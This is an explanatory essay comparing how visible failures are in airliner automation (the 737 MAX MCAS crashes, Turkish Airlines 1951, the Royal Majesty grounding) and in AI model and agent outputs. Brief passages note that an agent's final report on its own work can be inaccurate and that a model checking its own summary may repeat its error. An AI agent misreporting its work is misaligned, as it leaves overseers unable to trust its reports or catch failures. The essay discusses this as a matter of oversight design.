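# How noticeable failures are in flight automation and in AI outputs

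## The steps between a failure and the right response

Modern airliners rely on automated systems that hold a heading and altitude, set engine thrust and, on some types, adjust the tail without a command from the pilots. More recently, people have begun giving work to AI systems that write text and code and carry out tasks on a computer. Both kinds of system sometimes fail, but they differ in how visible a failure is and in how much help the person in charge has once it appears.

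The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a well-known example of a visible failure. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading led the flight software to push the nose down repeatedly, while the captain's control column shook and a wheel beside the pilots turned by itself. Boeing 737 pilots already had a checklist for a tail surface that moves without command. By contrast, when an AI system makes a mistake, it often produces a paragraph or a file of code that looks like its correct work, and the user has no checklist to follow.

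The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the crews of three 737 MAX flights, two of which crashed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed pilots would. Other flight automation has failed quietly, and some AI errors are obvious within a second, so both sides of the contrast between them need testing.

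### Five questions

A failure can go unanswered for quite different reasons. Perhaps nothing looked wrong, or something did and the operator was busy elsewhere. An operator may also see the sign and misread it, understand it and have no procedure, or have the procedure and run out of time. Five questions keep these cases apart:

1. Does the failure change anything perceptible?
2. Does the operator notice the change?
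3. Does the operator identify its cause?
4. Does it point to a known response?
5. Is there time to respond?

A symptom is any effect of a failure that an operator could perceive. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis is working out what has failed. In a silent failure, the output looks normal to the operator, who can detect the failure only by looking elsewhere. The detection delay is the time between a failure and when someone responsible notices it.

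The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a silent failure that came before the Lion Air crash. A repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor, and nobody caught the error during the repair or the installation. A sensor with a constant offset still moves and sends a signal, and only a comparison with a known angle reveals the offset. The revised repair manual ends with an independent check for it.

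US certification rules for airliners already contain something close to the five questions. The alerting rule that the NTSB quotes requires warnings to give the crew the information to identify an abnormal condition and determine the appropriate action, if any. Warnings must also be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible", including when several appear together. FAA guidance on the same rule adds that the corrective action is normally given in a checklist and taught in pilot training, or is part of basic airmanship. The passage does not mention time, but after the crashes the FAA separately required that safe flight not depend on how promptly the crew performs an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

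### The aircraft parts and the checklist

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an airliner's tail. On the 737 the whole surface tilts, and its angle determines whether the aircraft's nose tends to rise or fall without pilot input. The elevators are hinged panels at the stabilizer's rear edge, which the pilot moves by pulling or pushing the control column. Trimming the aircraft means setting the stabilizer so that the pilot can fly without a steady pull or push. If the stabilizer is too far nose-down, the pilot has to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level, and past a certain point the elevators cannot counteract the stabilizer. According to the FAA, repeated software commands took the 737 MAX past that point.

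An electric motor tilts the stabilizer. Pilots run the motor with thumb switches on the control wheel, and the flight computers can run it too. Either way, two large trim wheels, one on each side of the console between the pilots, turn as the stabilizer moves. A pilot can also turn a trim wheel by hand to move the stabilizer without the motor. Two cutout switches on the console disconnect the motor from both the thumb switches and the computers.

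A trim wheel can turn by itself when nothing is wrong. Both the MAX and the preceding 737 generation have a Speed Trim System, which moves the stabilizer during manual flight when the airspeed drifts from its trimmed value. Pilots of these aircraft therefore see the wheel move on its own on ordinary flights, and have to judge whether a particular movement fits the situation.

Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. A vane on each side of the forward fuselage measures the angle, and the stick shaker vibrates the control column when the measurements suggest an approaching stall.

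The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the 737 MAX. It moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. Boeing added it to offset the MAX's tendency to pitch up at high angles of attack, which came from its larger, further-forward engines. The original version relied on one sensor and could repeat its command.

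The runaway stabilizer checklist covers stabilizer movement that the pilots have not commanded. At the time of the accidents, by the NTSB's summary, it told pilots to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle (the automatic control of engine thrust), set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and trim by hand. The later wording, in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), shows the logic more fully. It applies if the movement is continuous or occurs in a manner "not appropriate for flight conditions":

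1. Hold the control column firmly, and disengage the autopilot and autothrottle.
2. Control the aircraft's pitch and speed with the column and thrust levers, and use the electric trim to reduce the force on the column.
3. If the runaway stopped when the autopilot went off, leave the autopilot and autothrottle off. The procedure ends here.
4. If it continues, set both cutout switches to CUTOUT.
5. If it still continues, grasp the trim wheel and hold it.
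6. Trim the stabilizer by hand.

Pilots perform everything up to holding the wheel as immediate-action items, before they turn to the rest of the procedure. To do this, they need to recognize that the stabilizer is running away, but they don't need to identify the cause, such as a failed left angle-of-attack vane. Each action removes one possible source of the movement, and the next applies only if the movement continues. The cutout switches, for example, stop an MCAS command whether a bad sensor or a software fault caused it.

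This design depends on the crew recognizing the movement as a runaway, because otherwise they have no reason to start the checklist. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that crews would recognize it, because the turning wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column would reveal an unintended input. Whether pilots could reasonably have met that expectation is still disputed.

Delay also makes the last step, trimming by hand, harder. The FAA notes that two pilots may need to work together to correct the trim, and that flying slower reduces the air load on the stabilizer and therefore the effort required. A crew that starts late, with the nose already down and the speed increasing, needs more force to turn the trim wheel.

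### What a language model produces and what an agent adds

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. To answer a question or summarize a document, it calculates probabilities for the next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same procedure produces true and false sentences, often in the same confident tone, and has no built-in warning for false ones. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web, edit a file or send a message. Other software executes the command and returns the result, which the model uses to generate the next command. A failure can therefore be a deleted file or a message to the wrong person, as well as a false sentence. The agent's final report on its work is also generated text and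 can be wrong in the same ways.

The user can respond by looking up the claim, running the task again, undoing the change, or withdrawing the agent's access. Stopping an agent, like using the cutout switches, works without a full diagnosis. But it does not reverse what the agent has already done, just as the switches leave the stabilizer where it was when the power went off. Unlike the runaway checklist, none of these responses has a stated condition for when to begin.

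### Independent checks

An independent check is evidence about a system's output that comes from outside that system. A pilot feels the control column pull regardless of what the display shows, but the reader of an AI summary may have only the summary. The reader can often get the original document, but reading it takes the time that the summary was supposed to save, so this check may go unused.

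It can also be hard to tell in a cockpit whether two indications are independent. On the accident flights, the false sensor signal set off both the stick shaker and MCAS, and it lowered the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side. The shaking column and the low airspeed reading depended on the same sensor, so neither confirmed the other, though they might have seemed to. The first officer's instruments used the other sensor and showed different values. This was real evidence that something was wrong, but the disagreement alone did not establish which side was right. Asking a language model whether its own summary is correct raises a similar difficulty, since the answer comes from the same model and may repeat the mistake.

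The redesigned MAX software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors automatically and can respond without identifying which one has failed. According to the FAA, if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set period, the software disables the Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and indicates this on the flight deck.

### Physical symptoms and noticeable symptoms

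A physical signal can be impossible to miss and still leave the operator unsure what it means. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, quotes the airline captain Chesley Sullenberger in *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020). Sullenberger described how a single sensor failure set off both the stick shaker, which warns that the aircraft is too slow, and a loud clacker, which warns that it is too fast. Those warnings call for opposite corrections, and neither indicates a problem with the stabilizer. The unreliable-airspeed procedure that the FAA made mandatory in 2020 now cautions pilots that the two warnings may be false or occur at the same time.

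A software error can be obvious even when nothing physical happens. If a language model writes a program that calls a nonexistent function, the program typically stops when it reaches that line and prints an error message with the line number. The table compares this case with a runaway stabilizer and a wrong figure in an AI summary.

| Question | Runaway stabilizer on the original MAX | Wrong figure in an AI summary | AI-written program that calls a missing function |
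|---|---|---|---|
| Anything perceptible? | Wheel turns, column grows heavy, nose drops | Nothing in the summary itself, if the figure is plausible | Program stops with an error message |
| Does the operator notice? | Likely, though other alerts compete for attention | Only with outside knowledge or a look at the source | Yes, once someone runs that part of the program |
| Cause identified? | Hard to isolate among the alerts | Easy to locate with the source at hand | The message usually names the line |
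| Known response? | Yes, the runaway stabilizer checklist | Correct the figure | Correct the call and run it again |
| Time to respond? | Very little near the ground | Until someone relies on the figure | Usually ample during testing |

The difficulty comes at different steps in the two cases. With the summary, nearly all of it is in noticing the error, and fixing it afterward is trivial. The MAX crews noticed several alarming signals, but had trouble working out which to act on and acting soon enough.

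A failure can also be easy to handle when the alert is small. When the redesigned system loses MCAS, a caution light and a light marked SPEED TRIM FAIL come on. The accompanying procedure lists the Speed Trim and MCAS functions as inoperative and instructs the crew to "Continue normal operation." A bad sensor can still shake the column and corrupt an airspeed display, so the crew may have other work to do, but the loss of MCAS itself requires no urgent action.

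## Why the symptoms did not lead straight to the checklist

The runaway stabilizer checklist helps only if the crew recognizes a runaway. Boeing had to predict whether pilots would recognize one, because that prediction affected how much protection the design needed.

Manufacturers rate each possible failure of a system as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A more severe rating brings stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, meaning the failure should be rare and could reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. The NTSB notes that Boeing chose this rating on the assumption that the pilots would respond in time.

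### What Boeing assumed and tested

Boeing told NTSB investigators it had assumed pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded movement and could override it by moving the controls in the usual direction, without a special procedure. It also assumed this would take no exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and that they would carry out the emergency steps they had memorized. Boeing used these assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance, for all its models. Boeing concluded that pilots would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for one.

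To test the hazard, Boeing put pilots in an engineering simulator and moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as an MCAS command would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose go down, and they felt the column grow heavier. Boeing wanted to know how they would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a bad angle-of-attack sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

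KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigator's final report on the Lion Air crash, gives more detail on the test. The simulator pilots let the stabilizer move to the limit of MCAS's authority and beyond before they began to recover. They could recover with the elevators alone and did not need the cutout switches, which were available. In March 2016 Boeing raised the largest MCAS command at low speed to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. It reassessed the hazard and kept the "major" rating because it considered the high-speed case, which had barely changed, more severe.

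These results showed only that a pilot can recover when the aircraft starts in trim and the stabilizer is the only problem. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain reversed only part of the first nose-down movement, so the second began with the aircraft already out of trim. The assumption about strength also failed once a pilot fell behind with the trimming. Near the end of Lion Air flight 610, the force on the control column reached 103 pounds and the aircraft kept descending. Certification rules require control tests in which the limit for a brief two-handed pull is 75 pounds.

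### Trim that did not behave like a runaway

MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts. On Lion Air 610, the first burst lasted about 10 seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up with the thumb switches, and the next burst began about 5 seconds after they let go. Later in the flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered nearly every burst.

A pilot could reasonably conclude from this pattern that the trim was still under control, since pressing the thumb switches stopped or reversed the movement. Boeing's prediction about the checklist concerned continuous movement. The FAA's broader 2020 wording describes the bursts much better because it also covers movement unsuited to the flight conditions. But the pilot still has to tell the bursts apart from routine Speed Trim movement.

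The flight before the accident shows how easily pilots can confuse the two. On October 28, 2018, the same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta as Lion Air flight 043 (LNI043), with a different crew and the same sensor fault. The captain saw the stabilizer moving without any input from the crew, considered it a runaway, chose the right checklist and cut power to the motor. Yet in his safety report to the airline he attributed the movement to the routine Speed Trim System, which he wrote was "running to the wrong direction", and he suspected that the difference between the airspeed readings was the reason.

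Pulling on the column also had an effect that pilots could not predict. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes a switch under the cockpit floor at the base of the control column. The switch stops the trim motor if the pilot pulls back while the motor is pushing the nose down, or pushes forward while it is pushing the nose up. A pilot can therefore stop many runaways by resisting them.

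Boeing disabled this floor switch whenever MCAS was active, because it had designed MCAS to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, and the switch would have prevented that. Pulling back could therefore stop a faulty autopilot command but not an MCAS command. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabilizer could not know in advance whether pulling would help. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error, in which the user cannot tell what state a system is in and so cannot predict what it will do.

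They argue that designers could have found the problem by drawing a model of the machine and comparing it with what a pilot would know. A clear cockpit indication, an alert or better training could then have given pilots the missing information. They acknowledge that they made the comparison after the accidents, when they already knew where to look. Still, the conflict follows from the design, and it bears directly on Boeing's assumption that pilots could override the failure by moving the controls in the usual direction. Pulling back could raise the nose for a while, but the stabilizer kept moving.

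### Alerts that led to other checklists

The crew also faced other problems before the stabilizer trouble began. On Lion Air 610, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway, and MCAS first moved the stabilizer almost two minutes later, once the flaps were up. By then the crew had seen an IAS DISAGREE message, meaning that the two airspeed readings differed, and an ALT DISAGREE message, meaning the same for altitude. The captain had already asked for the memorized steps of the Airspeed Unreliable checklist.

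This was a sensible choice because a crew warned of a stall needs to know its airspeed. The disagree messages also pointed toward particular checklists, while no message indicated a runaway stabilizer. To reach that checklist, the crew had to infer the problem from the behavior of the trim wheel and the nose, and from the force on the column.

The crew then tried to work through the airspeed checklist, but the failure they had not recognized prevented them from completing it. According to KNKT, the first officer took about four minutes from the captain's first request to find the checklist and start reading it. One step requires the crew to compare the airspeed indicators once the aircraft is in trim and stable, but MCAS kept pushing the aircraft out of trim. The two pilots' airspeed readings also differed by only about 15 knots, while the checklist treats a reading as unreliable if it is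 more than 20 knots from the expected value.

The airline's manuals did not settle which problem the crew should handle first. The training manual instructed crews to perform a checklist only after they had positively identified the malfunctioning system. This is good advice when several lights come on and there is time to review them, but it is poorly suited to a runaway stabilizer, where the crew is supposed to act on the movement before finding the cause. The handbook of checklists added that a crew facing multiple failures may need to combine parts of several checklists, and left the choice to the captain's judgment.

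One alert that could have connected the symptoms was missing. Boeing's certified design for every MAX included an AOA DISAGREE message, which appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ. But the installed software displayed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. Pilots who knew the message from earlier 737s had no way of knowing it would not appear. The sensors on Lion Air 610 disagreed by about 21 degrees, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

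The first officer tried to get outside evidence by asking the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transmission, so it was not an independent check. The radar measured the aircraft's speed over the ground separately, but this gave only a rough check on airspeed because wind makes the two differ.

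Aviation specialists already knew that a single failure could cause this kind of confusion. The NTSB quotes a 1996 FAA study which found that the many secondary warnings from a major failure can make the primary one hard to pick out. The NTSB also cites research showing that competing alerts can use up mental capacity and narrow attention, which delays the response or leads the crew to put the wrong task first. Boeing's simulator pilots did not face competing alerts.

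### Three crews with the same kind of failure

Three crews flew a MAX with a false angle-of-attack reading and repeated MCAS commands. They differed in what they knew and in who could help them.

| Flight | Prior knowledge of MCAS | Help available | Time to cutout | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNI043, October 28, 2018 | None, but the captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor | A third pilot, qualified on the MAX, in the cockpit jump seat | About 8 minutes after takeoff, following three automatic nose-down movements | Landed in Jakarta |
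| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | None; the manuals and training did not cover it | No third pilot; an air traffic controller who did not treat the flight as an emergency | Never used the switches | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Boeing had sent information to MAX operators four months earlier | FAA instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them in that position | Shortly after the second automatic nose-down movement | Crashed, killing 157 |

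The LNI043 captain had discussed the new sensor with an engineer before departure. When the stick shaker started, he gave control to the first officer, compared both pilots' displays with a standby instrument, and found that his own was wrong. He was looking down for the checklist handbook when the third pilot told him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer then said that the control column was too heavy to hold. Twice more, the pilots trimmed and the stabilizer moved again. The captain then went through the memorized steps for a runaway stabilizer.

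Even with these advantages, the crew did not respond immediately. The captain made an urgency call to air traffic control at 14:25:46 UTC, and the flight recorder shows the trim movement stopping at 14:28:08, more than two minutes later. The crew had enough control of the aircraft to keep flying despite the delay, contrary to what Boeing's safety assessment had predicted.

KNKT considers that the talk with the engineer may have helped the crew identify the problem. On Lion Air 610, the cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of the aircraft's recent faults before departure. The crew that spoke with the engineer also had a third pilot, who probably helped because he could watch the aircraft's path while the other two were busy. All these advantages were present on the same flight, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

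The Ethiopian crew should have known more than either Lion Air crew. On November 7, 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim, and instructed pilots to respond with the runaway stabilizer procedure. Barshi and colleagues write only that the crew "supposedly knew" about MCAS. But the crew discussed the cutout switches after the second nose-down movement and used them soon afterward, so at least one pilot had connected the movement with the right response.

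### How the Ethiopian crew lost control after using the switches

The captain had reversed part of the first MCAS movement and all of the second, so some nose-down trim remained when the switches cut power to the motor. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level.

The next step was to turn the trim wheel by hand. According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian investigators' early findings, the crew tried manual trim and it did not work. High speed is a likely reason, because it makes the wheel harder to turn. *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings* reports that the NTSB later said the pilots should have reduced the thrust themselves after the false sensor data disrupted the automatic sequence.

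About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed that the electric motor briefly moved the stabilizer nose-up twice. The NTSB takes this as a sign that the switches were no longer in the CUTOUT position. Restoring power made the pilots' thumb switches work again, but it also let MCAS use the motor. Five seconds after the second nose-up movement, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again and the aircraft began to dive.

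The LNI043 captain had also restored the power a few minutes after cutting it. The nose-down trimming returned almost at once, and he cut the power again. His crew then trimmed by hand until landing. The Ethiopian crew had no workable hand trim, and they were pulling hard the whole time.

The FAA's 2020 wording puts electric trimming before the cutout, which leaves little trimming to do with the hand wheel. A crew that uses the cutout first can identify the runaway correctly and still have an aircraft that is exhausting to fly. The Ethiopian flight therefore suggests that recognizing the runaway was not the only obstacle.

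### What the LNI043 crew did not pass on

LNI043 gave the airline a chance to find the fault before anyone was hurt. The stick shaker was active for about 96 minutes, the stabilizer moved by itself, and the crew flew most of the route without electric trim. The captain still continued to Jakarta, partly because none of the three checklists he completed included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 27 flights by 737s with stick shaker activation between 2001 and 2018, and only five, including LNI043, continued to their destination.

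In the aircraft's maintenance log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a light marked FEEL DIFF PRESS, which concerns the pressure system that gives the control column its feel. He left out the stick shaker because he thought the problems he had listed had caused it. He also did not mention the runaway stabilizer or the cutout switches. After landing, the crew returned the switches to NORMAL, which removed the last physical trace of the event from the cockpit.

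The engineer in Jakarta worked from the log and followed the procedure for an altitude disagreement. He flushed part of the system that measures air pressure, ran a test and released the aircraft. The fault-finding procedures for the two disagree messages the captain had reported did not include a test of the angle-of-attack reading. KNKT concludes that the AOA DISAGREE message would have led to such a test, and that the crew would most likely have reported it if they had seen it. A report of a stick shaker and a runaway stabilizer would at least have given the engineer reason to doubt that the problem was limited to air pressure.

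The captain also filed an electronic safety report with the airline, which mentioned unreliable airspeed, the altitude disagreement and the Speed Trim movement but again omitted the stick shaker and the cutout switches. He sent the same text to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia. The duty pilot thought it was an everyday aircraft problem and did not ask for details or contact the safety department.

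The safety department did not process reports outside office hours, and it acknowledged the captain's report at about 8:30 the next morning, roughly two hours after Lion Air 610 crashed. LNI043 was a serious incident under Indonesian rules, and the national investigator should have examined it.

The captain left things out of his report because his diagnosis was incomplete. He had stopped the trim movement without understanding that one bad sensor was causing it, along with the shaking column and the disagreeing instruments. That was enough to get the aircraft to Jakarta, but the people who had to repair it needed to know the cause, and he told them only about the symptoms that he considered separate faults.

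### What the investigators dispute

The official investigators and outside researchers agree that MCAS contributed to both accidents, but disagree about how much a trained crew should have been able to overcome.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB focused on the design process. All three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from what Boeing had assumed, and their responses also differed from one another. That pattern is difficult to explain by one pilot's weakness. The NTSB also cited the long-standing principle that an aircraft should limit the consequences of human error. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already warned that existing methods for assessing such errors were not very satisfactory.

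Barshi and colleagues argue that the pilots' confusion began before MCAS activated. A stick shaker just after liftoff warns of a stall too close to the ground for the aircraft to recover, and the remaining runway is probably too short for a safe stop. The immediate reaction is fear, which reduces the working memory needed to solve a complex problem. The shaking and noise then continued, although a stick shaker normally lasts only a moment. Even the captain of LNI043, which landed safely, reported a sense of panic and trouble communicating over the noise.

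Their explanation of what happened on Lion Air 610 is partly inference, since nobody could interview the crew. They think stress probably slowed the first officer's search for the checklist. KNKT thinks he did not know the procedure well, and notes that his training records showed earlier trouble with identifying checklists and handling the aircraft. Both may be true, since a pilot under stress is likely to forget barely learned procedures first.

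The case for crew responsibility comes mainly from the comments on Ethiopia's final report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB told the Ethiopian investigators in March 2022 that the crew could have recovered despite the nose-down commands by managing the situation appropriately with the procedures of the time. The NTSB wanted this added to the probable cause alongside MCAS. According to FlightGlobal, it rejected the suggestion that the aircraft was "unrecoverable".

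Solid evidence supports this view. The LNI043 crew recovered from the same kind of failure without having heard of MCAS. The captain of Lion Air 610 kept the aircraft flying through 21 MCAS activations with the thumb switches alone, and the crew lost control only after he handed over to the first officer without mentioning the trim. The Ethiopian crew also had written guidance that neither Lion Air crew had received, which is why the NTSB called Ethiopia's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading.

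France's accident investigator, the BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. Its comments focus on the period between the loss of the sensor's vane and the first MCAS command, when the stick shaker was active and the instruments disagreed, but the pilots had no trim problem. AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report* says the BEA and the NTSB had been asking for better treatment of crew performance since they saw a draft in 2021. So the BEA places the start of the trouble at about the same point as Barshi and colleagues, but it looks to that period for lessons about crew performance.

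The Ethiopian investigators defended the crew from the beginning. PBS's *Ethiopian Airlines crew followed Boeing procedures before crash, report shows* (2019) reports their preliminary finding that the pilots had performed all the procedures Boeing recommended and could not save the aircraft. Their final report described the pilots as qualified but startled by "confusing alerts", and treated MCAS as a hidden threat that the bad sensor exposed. The strongest support for their position is that the crew used the cutout switches, then found that the manual trim needed for the rest of the procedure did not work.

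Neither position fits every detail. The crew turned the electric trim back on, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they followed all the procedures, because the FAA had instructed pilots to leave the switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. LNI043 does not prove that the Ethiopian aircraft was recoverable at every stage. The LNI043 crew could still trim by hand after the cutout, and a response that would have worked in the first minute may no longer have been possible later.

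The NTSB appears on both sides because it considered two different questions. In 2019 it considered whether a manufacturer could rely on pilots to respond promptly, and in 2022 whether this crew could have recovered. Even if pilots can recover, their recovery may be too uncertain to be the main protection against a single faulty sensor.

All three crews detected the failure, and nobody in the dispute suggests otherwise. The first officer of Lion Air 610 reported a "flight control problem" to the controller about 40 seconds before MCAS first moved the stabilizer. The LNI043 captain made his urgency call before he found the remedy, and the Ethiopian pilots talked about the cutout switches before using them. The dispute is about why detection did not lead quickly and reliably to the right sequence of actions, and who should have made sure that it did.

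In 2019, the NTSB made recommendations that address this part of the problem regardless of who was to blame. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that can accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond promptly. It also asked for cockpit systems that show a crew which action to take first when several alerts appear together.

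## Automation failures that operators did not notice

A Boeing 737-800 lost speed until it stalled near Amsterdam, and a cruise ship sailed 17 miles off course. For much of that time, both crews saw roughly what they expected to see, although the correct information was within a few feet of them. In the later 737 MAX accidents, the crews knew from the first moments of flight that something was wrong.

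### Idle engines on an approach that called for them

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed about 1.5 kilometers short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on February 25, 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground by timing the reflection of a radio signal. During the approach, the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters read -8 feet while the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet.

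The autothrottle got its height reading from the left altimeter. Just before touchdown, it was supposed to cut the engines to idle in a mode called "retard flare", which could start only below 27 feet and with the flaps well extended. The altimeter's false reading met the height condition, and the crew had set the flaps for landing. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had reported a fault, but the left one marked its reading as valid. Its computer passed a self-test after the crash.

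The failure was harder to see because the right altimeter worked, and so did the autopilot that depended on it. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to keep it on the correct descent path.

The crew noticed the altimeter fault. The captain's display showed -8 feet, and a landing gear warning sounded several times during the descent. About 70 seconds before the stall warning, a third pilot who was observing the flight remarked that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. But neither the manuals nor their training had told the pilots that this altimeter controlled the autothrottle, so they had no way to know that the fault affected it.

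The approach hid the failure's effect on the engines. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up too close to the runway for its altitude, so the crew had to reach the descent path from above. This required descending and slowing down at the same time, and pilots expect idle thrust when they do both.

| Time | What the aircraft did | What could have seemed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By 10:24:23 | Thrust levers moved to idle at about 168 knots | The word RETARD on both pilots' displays |
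| 10:24:46 | Reached the descent path at about 1,300 feet and began to slow again | Still only RETARD, since the crew needed to slow down for landing |
| 10:25:23 | Fell below the selected speed of 144 knots at about 750 feet | The airspeed reading, and later a flashing frame around it and a nose pitched too high |
| 10:25:47 | Slowed to 107 knots at about 460 feet | The stick shaker |

For about a minute, the aircraft's behavior was consistent with the crew's plan. For the next 24 seconds its speed was plainly too low, but the crew were working through the landing checklist, which the airline's rules required them to finish by 1,000 feet. The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was new to the route, and the observing pilot was passing a message to the cabin crew.

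The crew noticed the problem only when the stick shaker warned of an approaching stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and was too low, at 350 feet, to recover.

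Other crews noticed the same fault. It had occurred on this aircraft on each of the two previous days, and both crews switched off the automation and continued safely. The Dutch Safety Board also learned of four similar events in which the pilots disconnected the autothrottle. All four aircraft were in a stable approach on the descent path, where an airliner normally needs some thrust, so an unexpected cut to idle would have quickly caused a noticeable loss of speed. The comparison is imperfect because Boeing alerted all 737 operators a week after the accident, and some of these crews may have been forewarned.

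Boeing had reviewed two such events in 2004 and decided that they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough indications to step in. That was a fair prediction for a stable approach, but it was wrong when the approach gave the crew a reason to expect idle engines.

Pilots reported few of these faults to the people who could have judged how common they were. Recorded data from the accident aircraft contained 148 false altimeter heights in 1,143 flights, of which pilots had reported only a small number. Some false heights were above 2,500 feet, so the display did not show them. In other cases the pilots may have missed the reading or thought it unimportant. The crews in the two previous incidents on this aircraft did not write them up because the fault had not come back on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground. Boeing estimated that in 2008 there were 456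 cases across the fleet in which one altimeter gave a false height without a failure warning. That year it received 15 reports of altimeter errors that affected the automatic flight system.

After the crash, the Dutch investigators asked Boeing about giving pilots an in-flight procedure for this failure. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a readily identifiable failure, one identified by an alert or fault warning, and that this failure had no such alert or warning. It also thought the possible effects were too varied for one checklist. The runaway stabilizer checklist, by contrast, starts from movement that the pilots can see and feel.

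Boeing already had a partial remedy that did not rely on the pilots. From 2006, new 737s came with software that compared the two altimeters' readings and blocked the retard mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had a different maker's autothrottle and could not use the software. Tests after the accident showed that the software did not always block the mode when it should have.

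### A ship's position that no longer came from satellites

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. The next night it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a known starting point and the ship's speed and heading. The receiver still displayed latitude and longitude in the usual format. Dead reckoning did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west-southwest, so the error grew slowly.

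The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's. From then on, its small screen showed SOL and DR, for a lost satellite solution and dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant and read positions from the same screen every hour to plot on the chart, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The receiver could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

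The GPS receiver also attached a code to its data marking the position as invalid. The autopilot, built by another company, was not programmed to read that code. Its designers had assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions. The autopilot therefore steered the ship along its planned route using false positions, and the radar display showed the ship on track.

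An automatic cross-check also failed. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and was meant to sound an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed sensor, so their errors were nearly identical and the alarm did not sound.

The crew had reason to trust the alarm. They had often seen signal interference make the GPS fail. When it did, the radar map jumped about and the alarm usually went off. None of that happened on this voyage. The NTSB thinks the officers probably saw no need to doubt the position, because the GPS failures they had seen before were obvious.

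The ship had an independent second receiver that used Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the receivers, since regular comparisons should have exposed the widening gap. The depth sounder's alarm could also have warned the crew, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in port.

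As the ship neared the coast, the officers interpreted further evidence to fit the position they already believed was correct. The chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. A radar target appeared at about the right time and place, and he took it for that buoy, although glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The target was probably a different buoy, 17 miles to the west, that happened to appear where he expected the first one.

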